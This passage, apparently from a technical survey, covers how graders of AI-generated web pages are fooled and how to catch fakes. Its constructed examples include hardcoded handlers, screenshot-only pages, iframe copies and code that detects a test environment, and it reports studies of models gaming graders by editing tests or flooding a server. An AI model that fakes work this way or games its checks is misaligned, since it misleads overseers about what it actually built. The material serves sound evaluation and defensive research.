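Suppose another version of the polished tracker looks the same when it opens, but its Add button works. A grader that receives only an opening screenshot of each version cannot tell them apart.

The argument is general. Let *o*(*A*) be everything that a grader observes of artifact *A*, and let *g* be the procedure that turns these observations into a score. If *o*(*A*) = *o*(*B*), then

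*g*(*o*(*A*)) = *g*(*o*(*B*)).

When a real implementation and a faked one give the judge identical observations, their scores have the same distribution, though the scores may differ by chance if the judge is partly random. Using a stronger model as the judge doesn't help, because it would receive the same observations.

This also limits precision. Suppose 100 trackers look alike when they open, and 30 of them are fakes. If a judge sees only the opening screenshots and marks "the total updates" as met for all 100, its precision is 70%. Marking a random subset as met would also give 70% on average. To do better, the judge has to see some difference between the working trackers and the fakes.

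According to the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), relying mainly on rendered pages makes evaluation scalable but biases the field towards correctness of appearance. A judge can use source code to tell a real implementation from a fake that looks the same, but only if it notices the difference. Wu and colleagues compared automated verdicts with human ones on 218 test cases and found a false positive rate of 19.0% for a judge that read the code and 12.2% for an agent that used the site.

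A grader that visits more states can detect more fakes, but it still can't distinguish two artifacts that match at every step it takes. If a model has access to those steps in advance, it can write a page that behaves correctly only when the grader follows them.

### Changed inputs

A constructed example is the rehearsed tracker, which opens with a total of $70.00, a Food bar 160 pixels high and a Transport bar 120 pixels high. All of its logic is in one handler:

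```js
addButton.addEventListener("click", () => {
  total.textContent = "$82.50";
  foodBar.style.height = "210px";
});
```

This tracker passes the whole scripted test described earlier. After the test enters the $12.50 lunch, the total is $82.50 and the ratio of the bars is 210/120, or 1.75, as expected. The test then enters −5 and checks that the total remains $82.50, which it does because the handler writes the same number again.

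The remedy is to enter something that the model couldn't have prepared for. The table continues the test with two more expenses. It also includes a fake that adds $12.50 on every click, whatever the visitor has typed:

| Action | Correct total | Correct bars (Food, Transport) | Rehearsed tracker | Fake that adds $12.50 per click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open the page | $70.00 | $40.00, $30.00 | $70.00 | $70.00 |
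| Add $12.50, Food | $82.50 | $52.50, $30.00 | $82.50 | $82.50 |
| Add $17.36, Transport | $99.86 | $52.50, $47.36 | $82.50 | $95.00 |
| Add $4.09, Food | $103.95 | $56.59, $47.36 | $82.50 | $107.50 |

The second expense exposes both fakes. Because it uses a different category, it would also catch a tracker that computes the total correctly but always raises the Food bar. A chart with fixed values would still show $40 and $30 at the end. The grader can catch that even without knowing the right answer, because the bars add up to $70.00 when they should add up to the total of $103.95.

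The grader should draw the amounts at random, and only after the model has finished. Suppose they range from $0.01 to $99.99, and a fake contains the right answers for 100 of these 9,999 amounts. It has about a 1% chance of passing one random test and a 0.01% chance of passing two. Recording the random seed makes the test repeatable and lets the grader use the same amounts for every artifact in a comparison. Random inputs are much worse at finding rare faults in real code. If a bug affects 5% of amounts, three random expenses miss it 86% of the time, so the grader should add deliberate edge cases such as zero and very large sums.

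Wu and colleagues have a rule of this kind, which requires their agent to try a search bar with several inputs, including realistic ones and generic ones such as "1" and "a". Their separate usability evaluation, in which an agent simulates a first-time visitor, has no such rule. In one published run, that agent searched a news site for the weather in New York, saw a forecast and concluded that the site could provide forecasts for specific locations. A page with one fixed forecast and a heading that repeats the search term would have led it to the same conclusion.

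The data behind a page, like the input, can help reveal a faked feature. Suppose the owner of the expense tracker later asks for a search, and the grader looks for Food expenses in October above $20. If only one expense comes close to matching, a search that ignores the amount will still return the right answer. The grader should therefore enter a $30 Food expense from September, a $12 Food expense from October and a $25 Transport expense from October. Each fails exactly one condition, so any that appears in the results shows which condition the search ignores. Li, Ge and colleagues ask the builder to include near misses like these in its mock data. They saw a risk that a model given only a site's name and its list of tasks would tailor the site to those tasks, and might even reduce a task to a single click.

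For charts, the grader can edit the data in a copy of the project, rebuild it and open the page. If the grader changes the groceries from $40 to $55, the total should be $85.00 and the Food bar should represent $55. Without the rebuild, this check would wrongly reject a page whose chart is computed at build time. Even after a rebuild, the check would wrongly reject a fixed drawing made for a request like "draw a bar chart of these five numbers", which doesn't ask for the chart to update.

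Changed inputs can also make genuine artifacts fail for other reasons. A tracker may offer a category called "Travel" instead of "Transport", require a date, or write the total as "$1,040.00" when the test expects "1040.00". A search over eight sample articles may correctly return nothing about the climate. The grader can avoid most of these problems by taking categories and search terms from the page and comparing totals as numbers instead of strings.

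### Traces of the test in the code

A fixed answer often appears in the source code. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, extracts the text strings and numbers from a submission and looks for those that also occur in the tests. In the rehearsed tracker, this finds 82.50, which appears nowhere in the request. In a genuine tracker, it would also find 40 and 30, which come from the request's sample data. *TestJack* treats common constants and standard error messages as usually harmless, and leaves a person to judge each match.

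Its other warning signs include branches that test for exactly the inputs in the test suite, submissions that implement only the few functions the tests call, and code that detects a test environment. A web page can easily detect one by reading `navigator.webdriver`, which browsers under automated control normally set to true, and could then behave well only for the grader. Legitimate pages also read this property, for instance to leave bots out of their visitor statistics, so the grader should run the page with it set to true and then to false, and compare the behaviour.

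Dead code is harder to spot by reading. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that were asked to write a software library and had access to the test suite. They satisfied the tests by putting the expected state directly into a throwaway demo, while the library was unused or missing. A web version would be the rehearsed tracker with a well-written `addExpense` function that nothing calls. A judge that reads the code might give credit for the function, but counters like those of Liu and colleagues would show that it never ran.

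A fake could defeat the counters by calling the function and ignoring its result. The grader can catch this with ablation, which means removing a piece of code and seeing what changes. *Building to the Test* uses a version that replaces the original with code that does nothing. If the grader empties `addExpense` and the total still goes from $70.00 to $82.50, the new total must come from somewhere else. That can be honest, since a tracker may have one function for the button and another for the Enter key. Code that never runs can also be a legitimate fallback for older browsers. The counters and ablation are therefore best used to decide where to look next.

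These inspections take time, and they matter most for artifacts that would otherwise get credit. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a model judge to examine the code of submissions that had already passed the tests. The page or its code may contain text aimed at the judge, such as a hidden request for full marks, so a model judge should treat everything in an artifact as evidence and never as instructions.

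Hiding the tests makes them harder to prepare for, but a hidden test can be unfair. If the expense tracker's test suite required expenses to appear newest first, a genuine tracker that listed them in order of entry would fail for breaking an unstated rule. The Beam developers used additional judges to check whether hidden tests demanded assumptions that the task didn't support. Hiding the tests also doesn't ensure that the work is complete. In *Building to the Test*, agents without access to the tests built too little of the library.

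### A picture in place of the page

When the target is a screenshot, the most direct fake is to display that screenshot. This example is constructed:

```html
<body style="margin: 0">
  <img src="target.png" width="1280">
</body>
```

A page that only displays a screenshot of the target matches it pixel for pixel in a window of the right size. SSIM and the cosine similarity of the embeddings are then both 1, and a vision model comparing the two screenshots receives identical images. Design2Code's element matching (Si et al.) would catch this fake, because it reads the page's text from the HTML and would find none.

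A model can easily copy the target image into its project only if it has the image as a file. An agent working in a folder that contains the screenshot can copy it, while a model that has only seen the image in its prompt would have to redraw it. The grader can therefore search the project's files for the target, including copies that the model has cropped, compressed or encoded as text in the source code. It should compare images by similarity, because comparing file contents alone would miss altered copies.

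A more general check is to replace every image with a flat grey rectangle and take the screenshot again. The headings, paragraphs and buttons on a real page stay visible, but if the page is just a picture of the target, everything disappears, even if the model has laid invisible text over the picture to pass a DOM check. A legitimate poster or scanned document would also lose its words, and a photographer's home page might lose nearly everything, so the grader should measure how much of the text and how many of the controls disappear, and compare only the parts of the target that aren't photographs. The check would have to cover canvases too, because a script could draw the target on one, but then it would reject legitimate games and charts.

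Resizing the window gives further evidence. If the width goes from 1,280 to 640 pixels, a real page usually wraps its text onto more lines and keeps the letters the same size. A picture of a page either shrinks, so 16-pixel letters become 8 pixels high, or runs off the edge. Many genuine games also scale this way, and some genuine pages have a fixed width, so a failed resize shouldn't count as proof of faking by itself.

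A milder version uses real elements but fixes each one at the coordinates it has in the target. The screenshot matches and the text is real, but the layout breaks when the window or the content changes. Yang and colleagues checked whether their model, which they had trained on visual scores, did this. They measured the share of elements with absolute positions and found that it stayed low. A high share is only a hint of faking, since menus, badges and pop-ups often have absolute positions for good reasons.

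### Dead controls and empty confirmations

Controls without working handlers are well documented. The itinerary buttons are one example, and Guo and colleagues detected unresponsive controls in most of the deliveries they audited, though many of those are probably unfinished features or bugs.

Looking for a handler in the code is unreliable in both directions. React listens for clicks at the root of the page instead of on each button, so a working button may seem to have no handler. A handler can also be present but empty. It is better to compare the state before and after a click, provided that the grader asks for the right change. *WebVibe* (2026), a method for producing training examples of interactive websites, sets two conditions for controls such as filters, tabs and forms. If *a* is the state before an action and *b* the state after it, check *c* passes only if

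pass(*c*; *a* → *b*) = visible change(*a*, *b*) and correct meaning(*c*; *a* → *b*).

The polished tracker's Add button can meet the first condition by darkening, but it fails the second because the total stays the same. Links have more conditions to meet, since a click must change the address within the site, show the expected page and heading, and let the browser's Back button return to the previous page.

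Some working controls fail the first condition. A Copy button changes the clipboard, a Download button produces a file, and a Next button on the last page should do nothing. The tracker correctly leaves the total unchanged when it rejects a negative amount. For these cases, the grader has to check for the effect where it should occur, or set up a state in which the control should have an effect.

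A success message that appears when the action hasn't happened, like the "Expense added" message described earlier, is a subtler fake because the page does change, and in a way that fits the action. On a site with several pages, the grader can also open another page and come back to check whether the new entry is still there.

Reloading the page is a harsher test. It catches an artifact that displays "Saved" but stores nothing, but it also resets any working artifact that keeps its data in memory. The request for the expense tracker doesn't mention saving, so a tracker that returns to $70.00 after a reload still meets the request. Li, Ge and colleagues allow even a feature that is supposed to save data to use ordinary variables. A reload is therefore a fair test only if the request requires data to survive it.

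Sometimes a confirmation message is all that a page can legitimately offer. In the same run of the usability evaluation by Wu and colleagues, the simulated visitor typed an email address into the news site and clicked Subscribe. Its summary praised the message confirming a successful subscription. A front-end page with no server can't subscribe anyone, but the mailing list lies outside the artifact, so the message is a reasonable stand-in. A message alone is not enough for the expense tracker, because its list and total are on the page.

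### Recorded motion

An artifact can fake a simulation by playing back a recording instead of computing each moment from the one before. Suppose a user asks for a bouncing ball with a gravity control, and the artifact plays a short looping video of a ball beside a control that moves but isn't connected to anything. Several frames from one run would still show convincing motion.

Changing a parameter is again the most useful check, and physics predicts what should happen. A ball dropped from height *h* under gravity *g* lands after

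*t* = √(2*h*/*g*).

Switching from Earth's gravity (9.81 m/s²) to the Moon's (1.62 m/s²) should make the ball take 2.46 times as long to fall. A page could imitate this by slowing down a recorded video, so the grader should also change something that alters the ball's path, for instance by dragging a wall in front of it. In a recording, the ball would pass straight through the wall.

If the page has no controls, the grader can inspect its assets for video files, animated images and long lists of coordinates, or use code coverage to see whether any code that updates positions is running.

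Each of these checks can wrongly flag an honest implementation. A game may play a recorded walking animation while computing the character's position. A model of the solar system may read the planets' positions from a published table, which is more accurate than a crude simulation. Many games use unrealistic gravity because it feels better, so a strict test of the formula would reject them. Two identical runs don't prove that the motion is recorded, since a simulation with a fixed random seed repeats itself exactly, and graders often fix the seed. If the request was only for a decorative animation, such as a loading spinner, no simulation is needed.

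### The original site, embedded or copied

When the target is an existing website, an artifact can reach a perfect likeness by showing the original inside a frame:

```html
<iframe src="https://original-site.example"
        width="100%" height="900"></iframe>
```

This example is constructed too, but agents have done something close to it with other kinds of software. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) covers tasks in which an agent must rebuild an existing program. Some agents downloaded the real project's source code and compiled it, and others submitted a thin wrapper that passed every call to the original program. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied finished code from build folders and parallel source directories, or used a project's version history to find the fix they were supposed to write.

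Behavioural tests can't detect a page that displays the original site in a frame, because the original responds correctly to changed inputs, reloads and resized windows. A grader can tell the frame from a rebuilt site by blocking the network and reopening the artifact. The frame goes blank, as does a page that fetches the original through its own server. But a genuinely rebuilt page may lose its fonts, map or charting library, and a missing library can stop the whole page from working. It is fairer to supply local copies of common libraries and block only the original site, or to leave the network on and log which addresses the page contacts.

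A saved copy of the original site works without a network connection, so the grader has to compare its source code with the original's. Shared wording is weak evidence of copying, because builders may have been told to reproduce it. Li, Ge and colleagues, for example, gave their builders pages from the original sites and asked for the labels, headings and structure to be matched as faithfully as possible. The same prompt ruled out copying scripts, tracking code and hidden elements. Finding these in a submission is better evidence, since there is no reason for a newly written site to contain another company's tracking code. Open-source libraries and templates can produce long identical passages in independently written sites, so the grader should exclude them before comparing.

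Where possible, preventing faking is simpler than detecting it. *Maco-RL* removed build files, any installed copies of the project, and any history that exposed the fix. For a public website, the equivalent is to block the model's access to the original while it works and provide only the screenshots or pages that the task allows.

### Leaked solutions and gamed graders

Unlike the other fakes, a copy might satisfy someone who only wanted a working site, licences permitting, but its quality is not good evidence of the model's ability. Hamin and Edelman call this problem solution contamination, in which a model gets access to information that improperly reveals the answer. Preventing it requires removing such leaks from the test environment. The rehearsed tracker is an example of their other category, grader gaming, in which a model exploits a weakness in the automated scoring without doing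 what the task intends, so the test itself needs to be improved.

CAISI has counted both in its own evaluations, which used coding and security tasks rather than web artifacts and tested models from 2025 or earlier. CAISI searched old transcripts with a model-based tool, and people confirmed every success it reported. The tool's prompt lists the known risks for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, according to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*.

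| Benchmark | How the model got the result | Category | Share of runs (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Read a newer version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code for the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
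| CVE-Bench (attacks on known vulnerabilities) | Overloaded the server instead of using the vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

The highest rate comes from CVE-Bench, whose grader has the same weakness as a single screenshot. In some tasks, it checks whether the target server has stopped responding, which can't distinguish the intended attack from a crash caused by a flood of data. In one run, GPT-4o sent the server endless random data.

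The averages also hide differences between models. Of the five models the tool covered on SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found successful grader gaming only in o4-mini, on 5 of 498 tasks (1.0%). Attempts were much more common. For example, several models edited the test files, but the grader restored them before scoring.

We can't assume that any of these rates hold for websites, where the tests are often weaker and a model may produce a fake by mistake. But if deliberate fakes are nearly as rare there, most of the artifacts flagged by a usually accurate detector will still be genuine. Suppose 20 of 10,000 artifacts are fakes, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 18 fakes and about 200 genuine artifacts, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. A grader that finds a suspicious number in the source or a large image should therefore test the artifact again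 with changed inputs, or have a person check it, before deducting any credit.

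## Combining the checks and testing the grade against people

A grader may have a build log, scripted test results, a model's verdicts and an opinion on how the page looks. The method for combining these into one grade can change which of two artifacts ranks higher, even when every check is correct.

### One grade for each tracker

Suppose a grader has six functional items for the expense tracker:

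1. The page opens with the two sample expenses and a total of $70.00.
2. A valid expense raises the total by its amount.
3. The same expense raises the bar for its category.
4. A second expense, in the other category, raises the total and the other bar.
5. The form refuses an empty amount.
6. The form refuses a negative amount.

The last two items earn credit only if the tracker has already accepted a valid expense. The polished tracker therefore passes only the first item, and its functional score *F* is 1/6. The plain tracker passes all six, so its *F* is 1. Suppose a judge scores the polished tracker's looks at *L* = 0.95 and the plain one's at 0.60.

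The grader starts with a gate, a condition that an artifact must meet before anything else counts. The unbuildable tracker fails the build check, so it gets zero and has neither score.

For the other two, the usual rule is a weighted sum,

*S* = *wL* + (1 − *w*)*F*,

where *w* is the weight of looks. The grader could also multiply the two scores or take the lower one:

| Rule | Polished tracker | Plain tracker |
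| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, looks 30% | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Weighted sum, looks 50% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum, looks 75% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.17 | 0.60 |

The polished tracker wins when the weight on looks, *w*, is above about 0.70. In general, if one artifact leads by *a* on looks and the other leads by *b* on function, the better-looking one wins when *w* is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is 0.35 and *b* is 5/6.

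A weighted sum lets good looks make up for missing function. Multiplying the two scores or taking the lower one limits this, since the polished tracker can't score above 1/6 however good it looks. Both methods also grade the plain tracker lower than the weighted sum does, giving it only 0.60 even though it does everything the user asked.

None of these rules can correct a wrong functional score. Suppose a careless test credits the polished tracker with both refusals because its total never changes, and a judge passes one more item by mistake. Its functional score rises to 4/6, and it now beats the plain tracker by 0.63 to 0.60 under the product rule, by 0.67 to 0.60 under the lower-score rule, and narrowly with equal weights. Avoiding false positives on the functional items therefore matters at least as much as the choice of rule.

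The grader could also make the second item a gate, so a tracker that can't add an expense gets zero. But a single wrong verdict would then give a good tracker zero. The agent in WebDevJudge-Unit marked almost 30% of working features as failing, so a gate that relied on it alone would reject good trackers about that often. A build check is a safer gate because its result is rarely wrong, provided the test machine works.

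People also need a rule for combining function and looks. Li and colleagues told annotators comparing pages to put complete functionality first, unless the request was mainly about design, and to let looks decide between two pages that both worked well. The plain tracker wins under that rule, however large the gap in looks. An automated version would need a threshold for "works well", and a page just below it would lose to an uglier page just above it.

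### Weights from a survey

Many benchmarks choose their weights by judgment. *WebCoderBench* takes the weights for its 24 metrics from a survey at the project's industrial partner. Participants ranked nine perspectives, such as code quality, accessibility and functional alignment (whether the page does what the user asked), and then ranked the metrics within each one. The researchers kept only the 141 of 899 responses that took more than two minutes.

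A Borda count turns the rankings into weights. Each place in a ranking earns a fixed number of points, and a perspective's weight is its share of all the points. Each metric then gets a share of its perspective's weight in the same way. The published weights are consistent with a version in which the first of nine places earns 8 points and the last earns none.

This method keeps the weights close together. A participant who considers function ten times as important as anything else can't express that in a ranking. Each participant hands out 36 points, 8 of them to first place, so even a perspective that everybody ranked first would get a weight of only 22.2%, compared with 11.1% if all the weights were equal. The actual weights range from 9.0% for visual quality to 13.8% for functional alignment, so functional alignment came fourth on average and visual quality about sixth.

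The weights also depend on who takes part. The two designers in the survey gave visual quality a weight of 20.8%, while the 23 developers gave it 8.6%. The largest group, 39 people, worked in operations.

Because the metrics have different ranges, *WebCoderBench* converts each result *x* to a z-score before applying the weights:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that metric over all samples. A score of zero therefore means average for the systems in the test, and adding a new model would change everybody's score. The conversion also gives a metric its full weight even if the systems differ on it by amounts that no user would notice.

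A single perspective can move a model several places in the ranking. GPT-5-Codex-High was above average on all three perspectives that concern the user's request but came ninth of 14 systems. Its overall score was −0.03, in hundredths of a standard deviation, and maintainability alone contributed −7.52. That perspective measures redundant code and comments, neither of which a visitor sees. Without it, GPT-5-Codex-High would have come third. Ninth place may be fair for a team that has to maintain the code, but it is misleading for somebody who only wants a working page.

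Survey respondents ranked abstract qualities by importance, but they may have other priorities when choosing between real pages. Si and colleagues fitted their weights to choices between real pages, which is more direct, but text similarity received a negative weight.

### Points off for faults

Another way to combine evidence is to start with a provisional score and take points off for each fault. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, use this method on 1,000 requests for pages and applications. Their grader works in three stages:

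1. A vision-language model receives a screenshot of the full page, the error log and an inventory of the page's elements. It gives provisional scores for function and for aesthetics.
2. An agent explores the page while the grader records video, sound and screenshots. Its instructions are to interact and document, not to score. The grader pauses the page while the agent decides what to do, so that a game doesn't run on in the meantime.
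3. A judge goes through the evidence, classes each fault as critical, major or minor, and adjusts the provisional scores.

Yang and colleagues prefer this to a checklist because a sum of equal items gives a fatal fault the same weight as a trivial one. But it also requires the judge to get the severity right. In their worked example, Claude Opus 4.7 built a version of *Super Mario*, and the first stage gave it 8.0 out of 10 for function. The agent then found that the character couldn't jump far enough to clear the first gap. The final score was 7.0, which seems high for a game that players can't finish.

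Suppose a grader of this kind starts at 1 and takes off 0.40 for a critical fault, 0.15 for a major one and 0.05 for a minor one (invented values). The plain tracker loses 0.15 for its appearance, because the user asked for a clean and modern look, and scores 0.85. The polished tracker scores 0.60 if the judge records one critical fault, "the Add button does nothing". If the judge instead records each of the five failed items as a critical fault, the deductions total 2 and the score falls to zero. The grader therefore needs a rule for grouping faults with a common cause. It also has to count missing features as faults, or a page with very few features could score well.

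Cookie-Bench records artifacts that don't build as build failures and leaves them out of the later stages, so the unbuildable tracker would receive no deduction. This exemption makes sense when the test machine caused the failure, as it often did. All 856 installation failures among the single-file HTML pages were timeouts in the verifier, and 79% of the failures among React projects came from port collisions or problems with the verifier's paths. The other 21% were real errors in the code, such as importing icons that don't exist.

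Leaving those real errors out of the averages too could inflate the scores enough to affect the ranking. Up to about 5% of a model's React projects didn't run, and counting them all as zeros would lower an average of 80 by about 4 points. The models in second to fifth place are less than 4 points apart.

The choice of weights would also matter for the leading models. On interactive React pages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.8 for function and 84.7 for aesthetics, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 85.8 and 94.1. By the formula above, Opus 4.7 would rank higher in a weighted sum if aesthetics had a weight above about 0.18. The published totals aren't weighted averages, since every model's total is lower than both of its component scores (82.9 for Opus 4.7 on these pages). Taking the lower of the two scores for each page and then averaging is one rule that would produce such totals.

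### Two judges for one requirement

A grader may have two verdicts on the same requirement, for example one from a model that read the code and one from an agent that used the page. It can count the requirement as met if either judge passes it (a logical "or") or only if both do (a logical "and").

WebDevJudge-Unit makes it possible to estimate what each rule would do. Of its 502 cases, 279 are feasible on the page and 223 are not. Li and colleagues report precision, recall and an accuracy of 75.1% for both judges, and the following counts are arithmetic from those figures:

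| | Working, passed | Working, failed | Broken, passed | Broken, failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 reading the code | 251 | 28 | 97 | 126 |
| Agent operating the page | 196 | 83 | 42 | 181 |

The false positive rate is the share of broken features that a judge passes. It is 43.5% for the code reader and 18.8% for the agent, so two judges with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how often they pass broken features.

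If the two judges have recalls *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors are independent, then

recall with "or" = 1 − (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>), and recall with "and" = *r*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>.

The same formulas apply to the false positive rates. The last two rows of this table are calculations, not measurements:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
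| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code reader alone | 90% | 43.5% | 75% |
| Agent alone | 70% | 18.8% | 75% |
| "Or" | 97% | 54% | 74% |
| "And" | 63% | 8% | 76% |

Accuracy hardly moves. The two rules mostly exchange one kind of error for the other, and the reason becomes clear when the cases are sorted by what the two judges decided (again assuming independent errors):

| Code reader | Agent | Working features | Broken features |
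| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass | Pass | 176 | 18 |
| Pass | Fail | 75 | 79 |
| Fail | Pass | 20 | 24 |
| Fail | Fail | 8 | 102 |

When the judges agree, they are right about 91% of the time. When they disagree, as they would in about 198 cases, the feature is about as likely to work as not, so always siding with the same judge is little better than chance. Retesting those cases with exact instructions for the agent, or having a person look at them, would be more useful.

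The two judges' errors are probably not independent. About 31% of the broken cases involve a missing element, which should be easy for both judges to notice. Another 36% involve an element that is there but doesn't work, and these are the cases most likely to fool a code reader. Other cases may be hard for both. If the judges share many of their mistakes, a pass from both is less reliable than the table suggests.

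Li and colleagues tried an "or" in the version of their test where judges grade one page at a time and the scores decide which page is better. For items about dynamic behaviour, they accepted a pass from either the agent or the language model. For all other items, they used the language model alone. Agreement with the expert labels rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a gain of eight or nine of the 654 pairs for each model.

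The small gain isn't surprising, because an "or" changes the result only when the code reader fails an item and the agent passes it. By the estimate above, this happens in about 44 of 502 cases, and the feature works in fewer than half of those. The dynamic items also carry only a third of the weight in the final score. Li and colleagues describe the agent's role as high-precision filtering, but the agent could reject features that look plausible in the code only if the two checks were combined with an "and".

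### Ranking models and judging pages

A grader can rank models much as people do and still be unreliable about individual pages. The clearest case is the static judge in *The Verification Horizon*, which the Qwen Team tested on 671 web tasks and eight models. The judge sees source code and screenshots and scores each item on a checklist from 0 to 10. The average checklist has 25.9 items, of which about 38% concern function. The team used two judge models and two versions of the prompt:

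| Judge | Prompt | Spearman | Kendall | Agreement on individual comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 36.1% |

The Spearman and Kendall columns compare the judge's ranking of the models with the human one. Spearman's coefficient is

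*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / [*n*(*n*<sup>2</sup> − 1)],

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of models in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. Eight models form 28 pairs. The value of 0.714 means that the judge ordered 24 of them as people did, and 0.786 means 25.

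The figures in the last column look alarming beside the others. A judge choosing at random would agree with people half the time if every comparison had a winner. The judge that was better at ranking models also agreed with people less often on individual comparisons.

Ties probably explain much of this, but the paper doesn't define its "battle agreement" or say how it counts ties. If people called 45% of the comparisons ties, a judge that averages 26 scores would get nearly all of those wrong, because its averages would almost never be exactly equal. If it were right on 70% of the rest, its agreement would be about 0.70 × 0.55, or 38.5%. Ties on the judge's side would also lower the figure. The strict prompt spread the scores out more and raised agreement by one or two points, as fewer tied scores would.

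The number of comparisons doesn't settle the matter. The 671 tasks and 28 pairs of models allow 18,788 comparisons, but the team reports 15,698. That number is the same for both judges and both prompts, so the missing comparisons are presumably due to the human data or missing pages. If the team had removed the human ties, the most likely remaining explanation for the 34% to 41% would be frequent ties by the judge. Without the tie counts, those figures can't be read as the judge's accuracy on single pages.

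Even with no ties at all, random errors on single pages can average out in a ranking, as with *ArtifactsBench*. Suppose people prefer model A's page to model B's on 60% of tasks, and a judge agrees with people on 65% of comparisons, with random errors. The judge will then prefer A on an expected

0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 53%

of tasks. Over 671 tasks, chance moves this share by about 2 points either way, so the judge puts A first about 94% of the time. Over 100 tasks it does so only about 73% of the time. A grader that is wrong about one comparison in three can therefore be quite dependable for a leaderboard.

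If the judge were also biased towards B's visual style, and its expected preference for A fell to 48%, a comparison over 671 tasks would rank B first about 85% of the time. Adding tasks would make this wrong ranking more likely.

The correlations are based on only eight models. If those are a fair sample of the models the judge will grade later, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96. The Qwen Team also found that its two judges ranked the models almost identically, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because related models may share the same biases.

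### What the agreement figures count

Yang and colleagues tested their grader on 132 requests, each answered by four models, which gives six pairs of pages per request, or 792 in all. The grader and the human raters agreed on a pair if both ranked the same page higher or both ranked the two equally. They agreed on 61.6% of pairs for overall quality, 52.9% for function and 54.6% for aesthetics. When the judge scored after every step instead of waiting for all the evidence, agreement on overall quality fell to 40.6%.

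The three main figures aren't fully comparable even within that study, because raters ranked the four pages for overall quality but scored each page separately for function and aesthetics. Separate scoring makes ties more common and exact matches harder to reach. The study used ranking for overall quality because a pilot had shown that people found it easier to say which page was better than to give absolute scores.

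Comparing figures from different studies is riskier still. The agent that graded GLM-5 agreed with people on 94% of 130 checklist items, and the WebCraftBench grader agreed with them on 85.3% of 197 sessions. Here they are next to the other results:

| Grader | What it had to get right | Result | Expected without any skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent for GLM-5 | Whether one item passes | 94% | About 71% by passing every item |
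| WebCraftBench | Which of two applications a person preferred | 85.3% | About 50% if ties are rare |
| Cookie-Bench | Which of two pages is better overall, or a tie | 61.6% | About 50% if ties are rare |
| Qwen static judge | Which of two pages is better | 34% to 41% | Depends on the ties |
| Qwen static judge | Which of two models is better | 24 or 25 of 28 pairs | 14 of 28 |

The 71% assumes that the 130 items resemble GLM-5's React results, where that share of items passed. Cohen's kappa corrects for such differences in what a grader could get by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance,

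*κ* = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

If people and the agent each passed 71% of the items, *c* would be 0.71² + 0.29², or 0.59, and *κ* would be 0.85. With *c* = 0.50, *κ* is 0.71 for WebCraftBench and 0.23 for Cookie-Bench.

Kappa doesn't correct for how hard the judgments are. It may be obvious whether a button exists, but human raters can also disagree about which of two good pages is better. WebCraftBench's grader did better on lopsided pairs, so a sample with more of them would raise its agreement figure without changing the grader.

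The fairest comparison for the 94% is with the agent in WebDevJudge-Unit, which also judged single requirements and was right on 75.1% of them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 may be a much better tester than that older agent, but the cases also differ, and nearly half of those in WebDevJudge-Unit were broken. Sampling error is a smaller problem. The true agreement could plausibly be between about 88% and 97% for the 130 items, and between about 80% and 90% for the 197 sessions.

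High overall agreement also doesn't show that a grader catches fakes, because they may be rare in the sample. Suppose 4 of the 130 items belong to faked features. An agent that passed all four and made four other mistakes would still agree with people on 94% of the items. To find out how many fakes a grader catches, its developers have to plant some, as Bakshi did by disabling features of a 3D scene, and report the result separately. If they planted 50 and the grader caught 45, the true detection rate for fakes of that kind could plausibly be from about 79% to 96%. The test set also needs genuine artifacts that look suspicious, such as trackers with sample amounts in their code, because a grader that failed everything would catch every fake.

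## When the grade becomes a training reward

A model trained on a grader's verdicts learns to produce more of whatever scored well, including artifacts that scored well by mistake. Reward hacking means raising the score this way without doing the task better.

### How a score changes a model

Developers mainly use grades in two ways. In rejection sampling, a model writes several artifacts for each request, the grader picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those picks. Reinforcement learning also uses the low scores. In a common version, the model writes *K* artifacts for the same request, and artifact *i*, with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, gets the advantage

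*A<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − (*r*<sub>1</sub> + … + *r<sub>K</sub>*) / *K*.

Training makes artifacts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes the three expense trackers as one group, and two judges grade them (the scores are invented):

| | Static judge: score | Advantage | Interactive judge: score | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
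| Polished tracker | 0.90 | +0.37 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Plain tracker | 0.70 | +0.17 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Unbuildable tracker | 0 | −0.53 | 0 | −0.30 |

The static judge's scores teach the model to build but also to fake, since the fake gets the largest advantage.

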